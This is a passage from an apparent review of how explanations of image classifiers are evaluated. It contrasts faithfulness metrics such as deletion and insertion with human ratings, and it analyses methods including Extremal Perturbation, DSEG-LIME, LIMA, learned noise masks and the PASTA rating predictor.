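The study could have missed a small real benefit, because fifty people doing six tasks each give 300 judgements, which leaves a margin of error of at least six points. A network's accuracy without captions shows that it can use the image, but not exactly how much it used the caption when there was one. The results also don't show whether the maps were inaccurate or people misread accurate ones.

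Kim and colleagues contrast the maps with TCAV, whose scores closely followed what the networks relied on. But they did not show the workers those scores, so the experiment doesn't establish that people would have understood TCAV any better.

### Human attention as an explanation

If people's idea of what matters always described a model poorly, maps of human attention should score badly on faithfulness metrics. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, tested this on Qwen-VL 2.5, a model that answers questions about pictures in free text. Shen's method, also called GLIMPSE, combines the model's internal attention weights with gradients to make one map for a whole answer. The human maps came from an existing collection that records where people direct their attention when answering the same kind of question, and Shen averaged the maps of at least three people per question.

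Shen removed or restored the top 5%, 15% and 30% of image patches according to each map and measured how likely the model still found its original answer. The table gives the areas under the curves for 5% and 30%:

| | Deletion, 5% (lower is better) | Deletion, 30% (lower is better) | Insertion, 5% (higher is better) | Insertion, 30% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attention | 0.852 | 0.589 | 0.149 | 0.502 |
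| GLIMPSE | 0.855 | 0.617 | 0.134 | 0.424 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.904 | 0.723 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.782 | 0.027 | 0.251 |

The human maps did best on every measure, including those for 15%, so on average the places where people looked strongly affected this model's answers. This counts against the second premise, at least for ordinary questions about photographs, and suggests that choosing maps by people's approval would often have led to a reasonable choice here.

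But the people who made these maps knew nothing about the model. Their maps would be the same for a different model or one with random weights, so they would fail Adebayo and colleagues' first check. The maps identify evidence useful for answering the question, and a competent model will usually respond to such evidence. Deletion and insertion can't distinguish these maps from a description of the model. The hand-drawn outlines in the Dresden experiments had also exposed this weakness.

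The averages also hide individual cases. When asked what type of court was in a photograph, people looked at the tennis player. The model correctly answered that it was a clay tennis court, and GLIMPSE marked the clay surface and the lines. When asked which sex used a restroom, the model wrongly called it unisex, and GLIMPSE marked the sinks instead of the urinal. A person would probably have marked the urinal, and that map would have hidden the apparent reason for the mistake. These are selected examples, and they depend on GLIMPSE being right about what the model used.

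Agreement with people also influenced the design of GLIMPSE. Shen compared versions of the method by how closely their maps matched human attention and reported the settings that matched best. An earlier study using another explanation method found a rank correlation of −0.20 between its maps and human attention, and concluded that such models attend to different places than people do. GLIMPSE reached 0.25, which Shen takes as a sign that the earlier study viewed the models "through the wrong lens".

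That inference is weak because a method chosen for its agreement with people will make any model look more human. Shen also acknowledges that the two studies used different models and perhaps different questions. GLIMPSE's deletion and insertion scores are better support, but the human maps also do well on those metrics, which limits how far the scores can be trusted.

### Asking people a different question

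People can still be part of the evaluation, but their opinions shouldn't be used as evidence that an explanation is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves accept that user performance is important for measuring how useful explanations are in some applications.

Forward simulation avoids much of the problem because it scores people on how well they predict the model's output. In the husky and wolf task, preferring maps that mark the animal would not have helped anyone make that prediction. Matching tests such as the one for HU-MCD don't measure approval either, and people can do them without knowing how the network works.

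However, researchers need to check that an explanation depends on the model before they ask whether people can use it. Among explanations that pass this check, choosing by people's preferences can do less harm. For example, if two displays show the same importance scores for the same network, choosing the one people find clearer doesn't make the scores less accurate.

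## Can masks be made readable without losing faithfulness?

Viewers' preferences can only be used to choose among explanations that already exist. Several methods instead build readability into the search by favouring masks made of solid patches or whole objects. A size penalty like the one in MSI isn't enough, because a mask of scattered specks can also be very small, so these methods constrain the mask's shape as well. This constraint seems to reduce faithfulness only slightly when a network relies on a few solid regions, but it can produce misleading masks when the evidence is scattered or textural.

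### Penalising area and roughness

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel $u$ a mask value $m(u)$ between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (kept). In their "deletion game", a program adjusts these values to destroy the class score while blurring as little as possible:

$$\min_m\;\lambda_1\sum_u\big(1-m(u)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_u\|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(x_\tau;m)\big]$$

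- The first sum is the deleted area.
- The second is the roughness. It takes the differences between neighbouring mask values, raises them to the power $\beta$ and adds them up.
- The last term is the network's score for class $c$ on the blurred picture, averaged over small random shifts $\tau$.

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much area and roughness count. The "preservation game" instead tries to keep as few pixels as possible while keeping the class score high, so its objective penalises the kept area and subtracts the class score.

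The two masks below each keep four cells of a 6 by 6 grid, marked #:

```
   One block        Scattered cells

  . . . . . .         . . . . . .
  . . . . . .         . # . . # .
  . . # # . .         . . . . . .
  . . # # . .         . . . . . .
  . . . . . .         . # . . # .
  . . . . . .         . . . . . .
```

When every value is 0 or 1, the roughness is the number of neighbouring pairs in which one cell is kept and the other hidden. The block has 8 of these pairs and the scattered mask has 16. Suppose the network's score is 0.80 with the block and 0.95 with the scattered cells, and take $\lambda_1=0.01$ and $\lambda_2=0.02$. In the preservation game, where the lowest total wins, the block gets $0.04+0.16-0.80=-0.60$ and the scattered mask gets $0.04+0.32-0.95=-0.59$. The block wins, although the network responds more strongly to the scattered cells. Halving $\lambda_2$ changes the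 totals to $-0.68$ and $-0.75$, so the scattered mask wins.

The roughness term is there mainly to stop the search from exploiting quirks of the network, which Fong and Vedaldi found it tends to do when unconstrained, more than to make masks readable. One of their masks had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky instead of removing the pole that the network had recognised. Such masks lower the score but reveal little about how the network handles ordinary pictures. A smoother mask may therefore be more faithful as well as easier to read.

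They tested this by simplifying their finished masks into plain shapes and applying them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The class score fell quickly whether they filled the hidden area with blur, noise or a constant colour, even though they had used only blur to learn the masks. A mask that depended on a quirk of blurred images would probably not have worked with the other two fills.

Smooth masks can still be surprising. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar. The method also failed to produce clear maps for very small objects, and Fong and Vedaldi blame the area and roughness penalties for this.

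### Fixing the area

The grid example shows a weakness of this objective, which is that the result depends on weights that nobody knows how to set. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that score, area and roughness have no common unit, so the trade-off between them has no clear meaning. They fix the area instead. Let $\Phi$ be the network's class score, $m\otimes x$ the picture with everything outside the mask blurred, and $\mathcal{M}$ a family of smooth masks. For a chosen share $a$ of the picture, the method looks for

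$$m_a=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M},\ \text{area}(m)=a}\Phi(m\otimes x)$$

It repeats the search for several areas and reports the smallest one that reaches a required score $\Phi_0$, such as the score for the intact picture:

$$a^*=\min\{a:\Phi(m_a\otimes x)\ge\Phi_0\}$$

To hold the area fixed, the program sorts the mask values and compares them with a list that has the right number of zeros and ones. If a five-pixel mask should keep two pixels and its sorted values are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the penalty is $0.2^2+0.1^2=0.05$. This penalty also has a weight, but the researchers set it so high that its exact value hardly matters. For smoothness, they build each mask from overlapping, soft-edged discs, so it can't contain isolated pixels.

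Fixing the mask's area lets a viewer see which parts of an image matter most to the network's score. In the published examples, a mask covering 5% of the picture showed an elephant's tusk or a banjo's fretboard, and larger masks added the rest of the object. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the mask grew towards $a^*$. Masks for one example also changed clearly when Fong and colleagues randomised the network's weights, a check that Guided Backpropagation had failed.

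They describe $m_{a^*}$ as informative because no smaller mask reaches the same score. That is true only among smooth masks, and only if the search finds the best mask of each size. Carter and colleagues' specks show that non-smooth masks can be much smaller. The method also still requires an arbitrary choice of disc size.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Extremal Perturbation maps and found that they did not clearly help people catch a classifier's mistakes.

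### Building explanations from segments

Another way to avoid specks is to divide the picture into segments before computing the explanation, as LIME does for images. It hides random combinations of segments and records the network's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with one weight per segment, and highlights the segments with the largest weights.

LIME usually takes its segments from older algorithms that group pixels by colour and position. These segments often cut through objects or join them to the background. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replaced them with regions from the Segment Anything Model, which HU-MCD also uses. Their method, DSEG-LIME, drops segments smaller than 500 pixels, merges nested ones into the larger object, and assigns leftover pixels to the nearest segment. Users can also have it split the most important segments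 into parts, such as the doors and windscreen of a car.

They compared five ways of making segments on 100 images, using EfficientNetB4, a standard classifier, and adjusted the older algorithms to produce similar numbers of segments. They also asked 87 people to arrange the five explanations for each of 20 images from 1 (least effective) to 5 (most effective). The results for ordinary LIME were:

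| Source of the segments | Label kept when only the explanation is visible | Label lost when the explanation is removed | Incremental deletion (lower is better) | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything (DSEG-LIME) | 77 | 72 | 1.12 | 4.16 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 1.49 | 3.25 |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 0.81 | 3.01 |
| Watershed | 79 | 44 | 0.79 | 2.59 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 1.57 | 1.99 |

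DSEG-LIME was far ahead when the researchers removed the whole explanation, partly because its explanations were somewhat larger and removing a complete object is an effective way to change a label, as Vielhaben and colleagues had observed for concepts. It did less well on incremental deletion, which removes one segment at a time until the label changes. With three newer versions of LIME, its score on this test improved to between 0.44 and 0.50, better than any alternative. But people saw only the ordinary version, so the explanations they liked best were not the most faithful by this measure.

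Participants also ranked Watershed fourth, although it was best at keeping the label. They judged which picture best explained the predicted concept, so the study measured approval. Of the 87 participants, 28 were close to the research group.

The advantage of object-shaped segments was smaller on other networks. In tests with 50 images, ResNet-101 kept its label for 20 explanations from DSEG-LIME and 21 from SLIC, and a vision transformer kept it for 15 and 17. DSEG-LIME still did better when the explanation was removed. Object-shaped segments therefore reduced faithfulness little or not at all on these tests, but the samples are too small to rule out a modest loss.

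### Choosing a few regions in order

LIME estimates a separate weight for each segment, so it can miss regions that matter only together. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, choose regions one after another instead. Their method, LIMA, scores a set of regions $S$ by

$$F(S)=20\,s_{\text{cons}}+5\,s_{\text{colla}}+0.05\,s_{\text{conf}}+0.01\,s_{\text{eff}}$$

The first score is high when the network's internal representation of the chosen regions alone matches the target class. The second is high when the rest of the picture no longer matches it. The third favours confident predictions, and the fourth discourages choosing regions that look alike. At each step, LIMA adds the region that raises the total most. It builds the bottom of the ranking at the same time, which cuts the number of evaluations for 49 regions from 1,225 to 805.

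The first few regions in the ranking make a compact mask. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, had classified correctly, LIMA scored better than RISE on both insertion (0.744 compared with 0.535) and deletion (0.093 compared with 0.162, where lower is better). However, LIMA has an advantage on these tests because its two most heavily weighted terms reward nearly the same things as insertion and deletion.

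Chen and colleagues ran LIMA on superpixels and on Segment Anything regions. Superpixels are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and each picture had 49 of them. Segment Anything regions follow objects and their parts, and the researchers expected people to understand them more easily.

| Model | Insertion, superpixels | Insertion, Segment Anything | Deletion, superpixels | Deletion, Segment Anything |
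|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.744 | 0.715 | 0.093 | 0.191 |
| ImageBind | 0.746 | 0.734 | 0.128 | 0.221 |
| LanguageBind | 0.606 | 0.669 | 0.064 | 0.223 |

Insertion scores changed little for two models and improved for the third, but deletion scores were much worse for all three. LIMA's deletion scores with Segment Anything regions were also worse than RISE's.

Some of this is due to the size of the regions rather than their readable shapes. The researchers could not control how many regions Segment Anything produced, and they say some were too large and included areas that hurt the prediction. A large region removes important and unimportant pixels together, which flattens the early part of the deletion curve whatever the region's shape. The comparison still shows that a choice made to help the viewer can greatly worsen the score on one metric without worsening it on another.

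Chen and colleagues report no test on people, and argue that explanations should be judged "not by humans but by objective faithfulness metrics". In one example, an older method marked a clownfish neatly, but LanguageBind's score did not rise as the marked regions were restored. LIMA marked the fish and some of the background, and restoring those regions let the model recognise the picture. A viewer would probably have preferred the neat outline. This is a good reason not to judge explanations by viewers' approval, but it doesn't show that people can make sense of LIMA's masks.

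### Masks learned before classification

The methods so far are post-hoc, meaning they explain a network that has already been trained. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) instead trains the mask and the classifier together. One network produces a mask, the hidden parts of the picture are replaced with random noise that has the same average and spread as the picture, and a ResNet-18 classifies the masked picture. The same ResNet-18 also learns to classify the intact picture.

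Training penalises rough masks and pushes mask values towards 0 or 1, with most near 0. A plain area penalty would not be enough, because the mask network could satisfy it by dimming the whole picture evenly. Another loss term keeps the classifier's internal representations of the masked and intact pictures similar.

For the masked prediction, the mask is guaranteed to show everything the classifier received from the picture. Masking lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 70.2%, for an ordinary ResNet-18, to 68.0%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%.

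There is no such guarantee for the prediction on the intact picture, so Formby and colleagues tested the masks against Occlusion maps of the same classifier on 500 ImageNet photographs:

| | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned masks | 57.46 | 16.01 |
| Occlusion | 57.20 | 18.66 |

The insertion scores are practically equal and the learned masks have the better deletion score, though Occlusion did better on both tests over roughly the first 20% of pixels. The tests used the same kind of noise as the training, so they are less open than usual to the objection that damaged pictures are unfamiliar to the network.

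The masks often included regions that Occlusion, Grad-CAM and two other methods did not highlight. Formby and colleagues think this is because the mask network runs before a class is predicted, while the other methods explain one class. They add that a mask shows what is sufficient for a prediction, not everything that contributed to it. A viewer therefore can't assume that every visible region mattered. On ImageNet, the average mask value was about 0.5, which leaves a lot of the picture visible.

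Training the two networks together also risks encoding, as in the similar setup that Jethani and colleagues examined. A smooth mask can carry less information than scattered pixels, but it may still carry enough for a code. The experiments include no test for encoding and no survey of whether people understand the masks.

### Evidence that a smooth mask cannot show

Constraining a mask's shape assumes something about where the evidence lies. If a network relies on scattered details or on a texture, a smooth or object-shaped mask can't show this, and may be easier to read but less accurate than an unconstrained one.

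In *VISION DIFFMASK*, Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023) built a task where the evidence is scattered across the image. They trained a vision transformer to count the red patches in a 3 by 3 grid of coloured patches, which it did with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation should mark either all the red patches or all the others, since either set gives the answer. Their method learns to hide as many patches as possible while keeping the network's output almost unchanged, and it has no smoothness term. In their examples, it was the only one of four methods that always marked one of the two correct sets.

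Suppose the red patches are in the four corners and a mask may keep only four patches. Marking the corners gives a roughness of 8, while a 2 by 2 block in one corner gives 4. With a strong enough roughness penalty, the block scores better, and a viewer sees one red patch and three irrelevant ones. If the mask has to be a rectangle that preserves the answer, it must cover the whole grid. That mask is accurate, but a viewer can't learn from it what the network counts.

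On ordinary photographs, the same method mostly produced connected masks that covered the main objects, even without a smoothness term. So a readable mask doesn't always need a constraint on shape. On CIFAR-10, the method did best of the four when the least important patches were removed first, but third when the most important were removed first. Nalmpantis and colleagues attribute this to its masks, which have hard boundaries and don't rank the patches inside them.

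Texture causes a different problem, because it can fill a whole segment. In an example from Knab and colleagues, EfficientNetB4 labels a cross between a horse and a zebra as "zebra". When the segments are whole objects, DSEG-LIME highlights the entire animal, which suggests that the network responded to its overall appearance. When the segments are smaller, it highlights the striped parts. The whole-animal explanation isn't wrong, since it includes the stripes, but it hides that they are the likely reason for the label.

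Segmentation can also fail. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, Segment Anything treated the whole picture as one segment, so DSEG-LIME had no separate parts to choose from. The older SLIC algorithm still divided the picture into usable parts. Formby and colleagues likewise say that their smoothness and sparsity terms suit distinct objects better than textures or diffuse patterns.

### Comparing scores with and without the constraint

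To detect such a distortion, a researcher can run the same search twice on the same network, once with the constraint on shape and once without it. Both masks should cover the same share $a$ of the picture and use the same baseline. The cost of the constraint is then

$$\text{cost}(a)=f(x_{\text{free}})-f(x_{\text{constrained}})$$

where $f$ is the class score and each $x$ is the picture seen through one of the masks. In the 6 by 6 example, the cost is $0.95-0.80=0.15$. Another option is to fix the score and compare the areas. If the free mask needs 5% of the picture and the smooth one needs 40%, the smooth mask probably includes a lot that the network doesn't need.

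If making a mask readable lowers its faithfulness score a lot, the constraint may be hiding real evidence, or the unconstrained mask may be exploiting a quirk of the network, like the swirls on the cup. A researcher can check by shifting both masks slightly and replacing the hidden parts with blur, noise and a constant colour in turn, much as Fong and Vedaldi did. If the unconstrained mask no longer scores higher, the constraint probably removed an artefact. If it still does, the readable mask is more likely to be leaving something out, and a viewer should see both masks or at least the difference in their scores.

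The published comparisons only approximate this test. LIMA's two kinds of region differed in number and size as well as shape. Formby and colleagues trained a version of their system on CIFAR-100 without the smoothness term. Its insertion score was 58.9, compared with 61.1 for the full version, and accuracy on masked pictures was almost the same (67.3% and 67.2%). Smoothness therefore seems to have done no harm there, but each version had its own classifier, which could adapt to the masks it received. A post-hoc mask is applied to a finished network, which can't adapt, so the result doesn't show that smoothing such a mask is equally harmless.

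If smoothing a mask barely lowers its faithfulness score, that doesn't prove the smooth mask is faithful either. A smooth mask and a scattered one can score equally well whether the network relies on the features in both or in only one of them.

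## How can human studies and automated metrics be combined?

Most human studies cover only a few explanation methods, because testing whether people can use an explanation takes volunteers, a task and control groups, whereas a deletion test needs only a computer. Some researchers therefore train a program to predict how people would rate an explanation and use its predictions in place of new ratings. Others use automated metrics to remove poor explanations and then test the rest on people. Testing people is still safer, because the most thoroughly documented predictor mainly measures whether an explanation matches what its raters would have said themselves.

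### A program that predicts ratings

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, built a predictor called PASTA from a collection of rated explanations that they describe as the largest of its kind. They took 1,000 images from four datasets and applied 20 explanation methods to seven classifiers. Fourteen of the methods produce attribution maps, and six assign weights to named concepts, such as "wheel" or "beak". Not every method works with every classifier, which left 46 combinations, and annotators rated about 21 of these for each image.

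Five people rated each explanation on a five-point scale for six questions:

1. Is it "consistent with how I would explain the predicted class"?
2. Can it be trusted?
3. Is it easy to understand?
4. Could many people understand it, whatever their age, gender, country or culture?
5. How much does it change when the picture changes slightly and the label stays the same?
6. How much does it change when the picture changes a lot and the label changes too?

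This produced 633,000 ratings from 24 annotators, who all lived in India and were between 19 and 37 years old. A psychologist helped design the procedure, and the annotators were trained and attended weekly meetings to clear up confusion. According to an earlier version of the paper, each annotator had 147 explanations to rate, but 633,000 ratings would require about 4,400 explanations each, so one of these figures must be wrong.

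Annotators often found an explanation clear without agreeing with it. Their average rating was 3.46 for ease of understanding but only 2.83 for consistency with their own explanations.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the ratings of attribution maps with faithfulness scores. A map scored higher the more the classifier's output changed when they disturbed the marked pixels, and the less it changed when they disturbed the unmarked ones. They tried four ways of disturbing the pixels, and no correlation between the scores and the ratings on any of the six questions was stronger than 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings.

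This is weaker evidence of a gap than it looks, because the faithfulness scores barely differed between methods. The methods' averages ranged only from 0.11 to 0.15 on ResNet50 and were all 0.02 on the two other main classifiers. A metric that gives every method nearly the same score can't predict which ones people will prefer. The extremes on ResNet50 are consistent with a gap, though. LIME had the highest faithfulness score and the lowest rating on the first question, while FullGrad, a gradient-based method, had one of the lowest faithfulness scores and the highest rating.

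### How the predictor works

PASTA first converts an explanation into a list of numbers, using a vision-language model that other researchers had trained on pictures and text. For an attribution map, the model receives the photograph with the coloured map laid over it. For a concept-based explanation, it receives a sentence listing the 15 most important concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues then train a small network to produce a rating from these numbers and the classifier's label, leaving the vision-language model unchanged.

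The target is the most common of the five human ratings. Training minimises

$$L=L_s+0.001\,L_{\text{mse}}+0.01\,L_r$$

The first term compares the overall pattern of predicted and actual ratings, and the second is the average squared error. The third penalises pairs of explanations that the predictor puts in the wrong order. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the human ratings for two explanations and $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_2$ are the predictions, the penalty for the pair is

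$$\max\big(0,\,-(\hat m_1-\hat m_2)(m_1-m_2)\big)$$

Suppose people scored two explanations 4 and 2, and the predictor scores them 2.5 and 3. The product of the score differences is $(-0.5)\times 2=-1$, so the penalty is 1. If the predictor had ranked them in the same order as people did, the penalty would be 0.

The only information PASTA has about the classifier is its label and the explanation. If a broken network and a working one produce the same label and explanation for a photograph, PASTA gives both explanations the same score. It therefore can't measure faithfulness, and Kazmierczak and colleagues present it for use alongside faithfulness metrics.

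### How well it predicts

The test used images and explanations that PASTA had not seen in training. The table gives rank correlations with the most common human rating for the version that did best on the first question. The last column shows how well a randomly chosen annotator agreed with that rating.

| Question | PASTA | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with how I would explain it | 0.50 | 0.84 |
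| Can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Many people could understand it | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Change after a slight disturbance | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Change after a strong disturbance | 0.20 | 0.79 |

PASTA is moderately good at predicting whether people agree with an explanation but poor at predicting whether they find it easy to understand. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that annotators agreed less with each other about ease of understanding, which makes it harder to learn.

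The last column makes PASTA look worse than it is, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the most common rating. Five people choosing at random on a five-point scale would each match their group's most common answer about 46% of the time, compared with 20% for someone outside the group. A fair comparison would leave out the annotator's own vote.

The researchers also measured how much each map changed when they added a little noise to the picture. Steadier maps got better ratings, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.33 for the first question and 0.19 for ease of understanding. These figures cover only attribution maps and are not from PASTA's test set, so they are only roughly comparable with PASTA's results. But they suggest that PASTA adds little to a simple measure of stability for judging whether people find an explanation easy to understand.

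The test may also overstate how well PASTA would handle a new method. The researchers split the training and test data by the 46 combinations of method and classifier rather than by the 20 methods, so PASTA could train on Grad-CAM maps from one classifier and be tested on Grad-CAM maps from another.

Kazmierczak and colleagues compared PASTA with an older imitator of human judgement, the Human Saliency Imitator, which predicts the map a person would draw. They used three methods, of which RISE and Guided Backpropagation were new to PASTA. The older program put RISE closest to human maps, then Grad-CAM, then Guided Backpropagation. PASTA gave RISE 3.11, Grad-CAM 3.15 and Guided Backpropagation 1.85. Kazmierczak and colleagues call the two rankings consistent, but the top two methods change places. With only three methods, the comparison shows little more than that both programs rank Guided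 Backpropagation last.

### Explanations designed to please the predictor

Kazmierczak and colleagues used PASTA to change the explanations themselves. RISE covers a photograph with many random masks and gives each one a weight according to the classifier's score for the visible part. They mixed in the predicted rating:

$$w=\lambda\,S_{\text{PASTA}}+(1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{class}}$$

With $\lambda=0$, this is ordinary RISE. With $\lambda=1$, only the predicted rating counts.

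Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. One mask keeps the lawn behind a dog and has a class score of 0.9 and a predicted rating of 0.25. Another keeps the dog's face and has a class score of 0.3 and a predicted rating of 0.75. At $\lambda=0.5$, the lawn mask has the higher combined score, 0.575 to 0.525. At $\lambda=0.7$, the face mask scores higher, 0.615 to 0.445, although the classifier responds three times as strongly to the lawn.

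The published examples include these two pictures, with faithfulness correlation measured on the finished maps:

| | Faithfulness, indoor scene | Predicted rating, indoor scene | Faithfulness, Renaissance building | Predicted rating, Renaissance building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 0.098 | 4.13 | 0.069 | 2.82 |
| $\lambda=0.7$ | 0.087 | 4.19 | 0.073 | 2.96 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 0.033 | 4.32 | 0.067 | 3.15 |

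At full weight, the maps began to mark unimportant regions as important and omit some important ones. For the indoor scene, faithfulness fell by two thirds, while the predicted score rose by 0.19 on a five-point scale. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that this setting does not account for what the classifier does. They also noticed that PASTA gives higher scores to maps that mark a large area.

At $\lambda=0.7$ the changes are small in both directions, and two pictures are too few to show whether the mixture helps in general. The ratings in the table are also predictions from the program that shaped the maps. Dembinsky and colleagues warn more generally that a metric may stop being a reliable test once a method has optimised for it. Only new ratings from people could show whether they prefer the altered maps.

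In another experiment, Kazmierczak and colleagues used PASTA to select the best of 13 explanations for each picture. Nearly half of the selected explanations came from FullGrad. The selected explanations had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all 13 methods, and the researchers conclude that PASTA can improve interpretability "without compromising their faithfulness". However, the average of all 13 methods is easy to beat because it includes the worst of them. Comparing the selected explanations with the one that had the best faithfulness score for each picture would have shown how much faithfulness was lost by using PASTA.

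All of these experiments use the version of PASTA trained on the first question, which measures plausibility. Some annotators also wrote their own reasons for a label, and they tended slightly to prefer concept-based explanations that used similar words. Choosing explanations by PASTA's score therefore has the usual risk of relying on human approval, even though no people rate the explanations being chosen.

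Kazmierczak and colleagues also used this version to study larger classifiers. Predicted ratings fell for several kinds of map as the classifier grew, probably because of marks in the background. Other researchers have found that some large vision models use background patches to store information. If these classifiers do too, the marks may be accurate, and the lower ratings would only mean that people wouldn't have chosen those patches.

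A predictor trained on whether people pass a forward simulation test would be closer to measuring usefulness, but it would need far more volunteers because a single right or wrong answer gives much less information about an explanation than five ratings do.

### Checking an automated judge against people

Researchers can check automated evaluations against human judgments on a sample instead of trusting them completely. In interviews for *ExCritique* (2026), all nine participants, from industry and universities, said that automated judges and metrics were becoming a popular way to measure the quality of explanations. One professor described having people annotate a small part of the data and comparing their annotations with automated evaluations of the larger dataset. Others doubted what the scores meant, and one said that "the most important issue is making sense of the score".

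*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) used this kind of check on written explanations of image labels. A language model graded the explanations on nine qualities, and three researchers graded a sample using the same instructions. The researchers saw the predicted label in green if it was correct and red if it was wrong, which may have led them to mark down accurate explanations of wrong predictions.

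Human ratings of a random sample can also correct an automated judge's average. If the judge gives 10,000 explanations an average of 3.6, and people rate a random 200 of them 0.4 points lower on average than the judge does, a better estimate for the whole set is 3.2. Researchers would need to do this separately for each explanation method, because a judge that overrates smooth maps may underrate speckled ones. If people rated plausibility, the corrected average still measures plausibility and isn't evidence of usefulness.

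### Screening before the human study

A staged evaluation gives metrics and people different jobs. A reasonable version has five steps:

1. Decide what question the explanation should answer, and for whom.
2. Reject any method whose explanations don't depend on what the network has learned.
3. Reject any method that can't beat random explanations on several faithfulness metrics.
4. Give the remaining explanations to people and measure how well they do a task.
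5. Compare them with people who saw no explanation and people who saw an uninformative one.

No source here sets out this exact procedure, but its parts are familiar. Doshi-Velez and Kim earlier ordered evaluations by cost, from automated tests to simple tasks with laypeople to real tasks with the intended users. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of Grad-CAM and related methods, supports using more than one kind of test because a map can be sharp but unfaithful, or can faithfully reveal a shortcut that people don't want the model to use.

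Dembinsky and colleagues' review is the most complete guide to choosing metrics for the screening. It covers tables, text and other data as well as images, and sorts the metrics into 41 groups, of which 18 directly address faithfulness (which the review calls fidelity) and 12 address plausibility. When in doubt, the reviewers consider faithfulness the most important property for trustworthiness. They advise using several complementary metrics with different reasonable settings.

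Few of the metrics have a recognised threshold for a good explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing scores with those of naive or random explanations. For example, lower deletion scores are better, so a score of 0.12 is a bad sign if randomly ranked pixels score 0.11 on the same network and pictures.

The screening should be lenient. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, Grad-CAM received opposite ranks on two automated tests, so keeping only the winner on one metric could have rejected the method that people used best. It is safer to reject only methods that do badly on several metrics and with several baselines. A method shouldn't pass or fail based on a metric it was designed to optimise.

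*SketchXplain* (2026) also evaluated explanations drawn as line sketches, first with automated tests and then with people, though the automated tests measured simplicity and meaning more than faithfulness. Two measures of simplicity gave conflicting results for attribution maps, which had the smallest compressed files but more local disorder than the line drawings. The researchers acknowledged that such measures might not capture what people perceive.

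### Matching the metric to the question

A map can be faithful and still answer the wrong question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, whose example of dog fur appeared earlier, proposes a framework called RFxG that sorts questions in two ways. A question can ask about one label on its own or about one label instead of another. It can also concern a narrow class, such as "sports car", or a broad group, such as "car". The framework adds four metrics, all of which black out the marked regions in steps and track the classifier's probabilities:

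| Question | What the metric measures |
|---|---|
| Why sports car and not convertible? | How far "sports car" leads once the evidence for "convertible" is gone |
| Why sports car and not other cars? | Fall for "sports car" and rise for the other cars |
| Why car? | Average fall across all kinds of car |
| Why car and not truck? | Average fall for cars and rise for trucks |

For the last question, let $G_A$ be the classes of car, $G_B$ the classes of truck, and $x_\alpha$ the picture with a share $\alpha$ of its pixels blacked out. At each step the metric computes

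$$\tfrac12\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{k\in G_A}\big(f_k(x)-f_k(x_\alpha)\big)+\operatorname{mean}_{j\in G_B}\big(f_j(x_\alpha)-f_j(x)\big)\Big]$$

and then takes the area under the curve from $\alpha=0.1$ to $0.9$. If the average probability for cars falls from 0.16 to 0.06 and the average for trucks rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the value at that step is $\tfrac12(0.10+0.04)=0.07$. Ordinary deletion would record only the fall for the predicted class, so it couldn't distinguish evidence for cars in general from evidence that separates them from trucks.

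The published scores don't seem to fit these formulas. Each group has at least five classes, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the average can't fall by more than 0.2, or 20 on the 0-to-100 scale the scores apparently use. But the scores for "Why car?" reach about 46. The scores may use the sum of the probabilities instead of the average, which would still allow comparisons between methods on the same metric.

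Changing the metric had little effect on how the methods ranked. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the same five methods ranked in the same order on all four new metrics, and the ranking under ordinary deletion differed only in two swapped pairs of neighbours. The best-scoring method overall, Iterated Integrated Attributions, came from a team that included three of the framework's four authors. However, each method produced a different map for each question, which may be the more useful part of the framework.

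In the fox task, for example, no explanation helped people predict the network. People had to work out why the network chose "red fox" over "kit fox", but each map they studied explained only one label. An obvious next step is to try maps that directly compare the two foxes. Nobody knows whether these would help, because all four RFxG metrics measure faithfulness and the researchers did not test them on people.

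### Testing the methods that pass

The question should also determine which task participants do. If an explanation is meant to help people anticipate a classifier's mistakes, forward simulation is a suitable test. If it is meant to help a doctor decide whether to accept a diagnosis, the doctor's decisions are a better measure.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes a survey in which students and researchers saw up to six unnamed explanations of an animal photograph and chose up to two as the best. Before the survey, a member of the team redrew the maps in a single style. This prevents people from preferring a method for its colours, but it may remove some of what makes the method readable in practice. The experience led the researchers to argue for carefully planned studies instead of simple satisfaction questionnaires. But their own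 survey measured preference, and it would need a task to show whether the explanations were useful.

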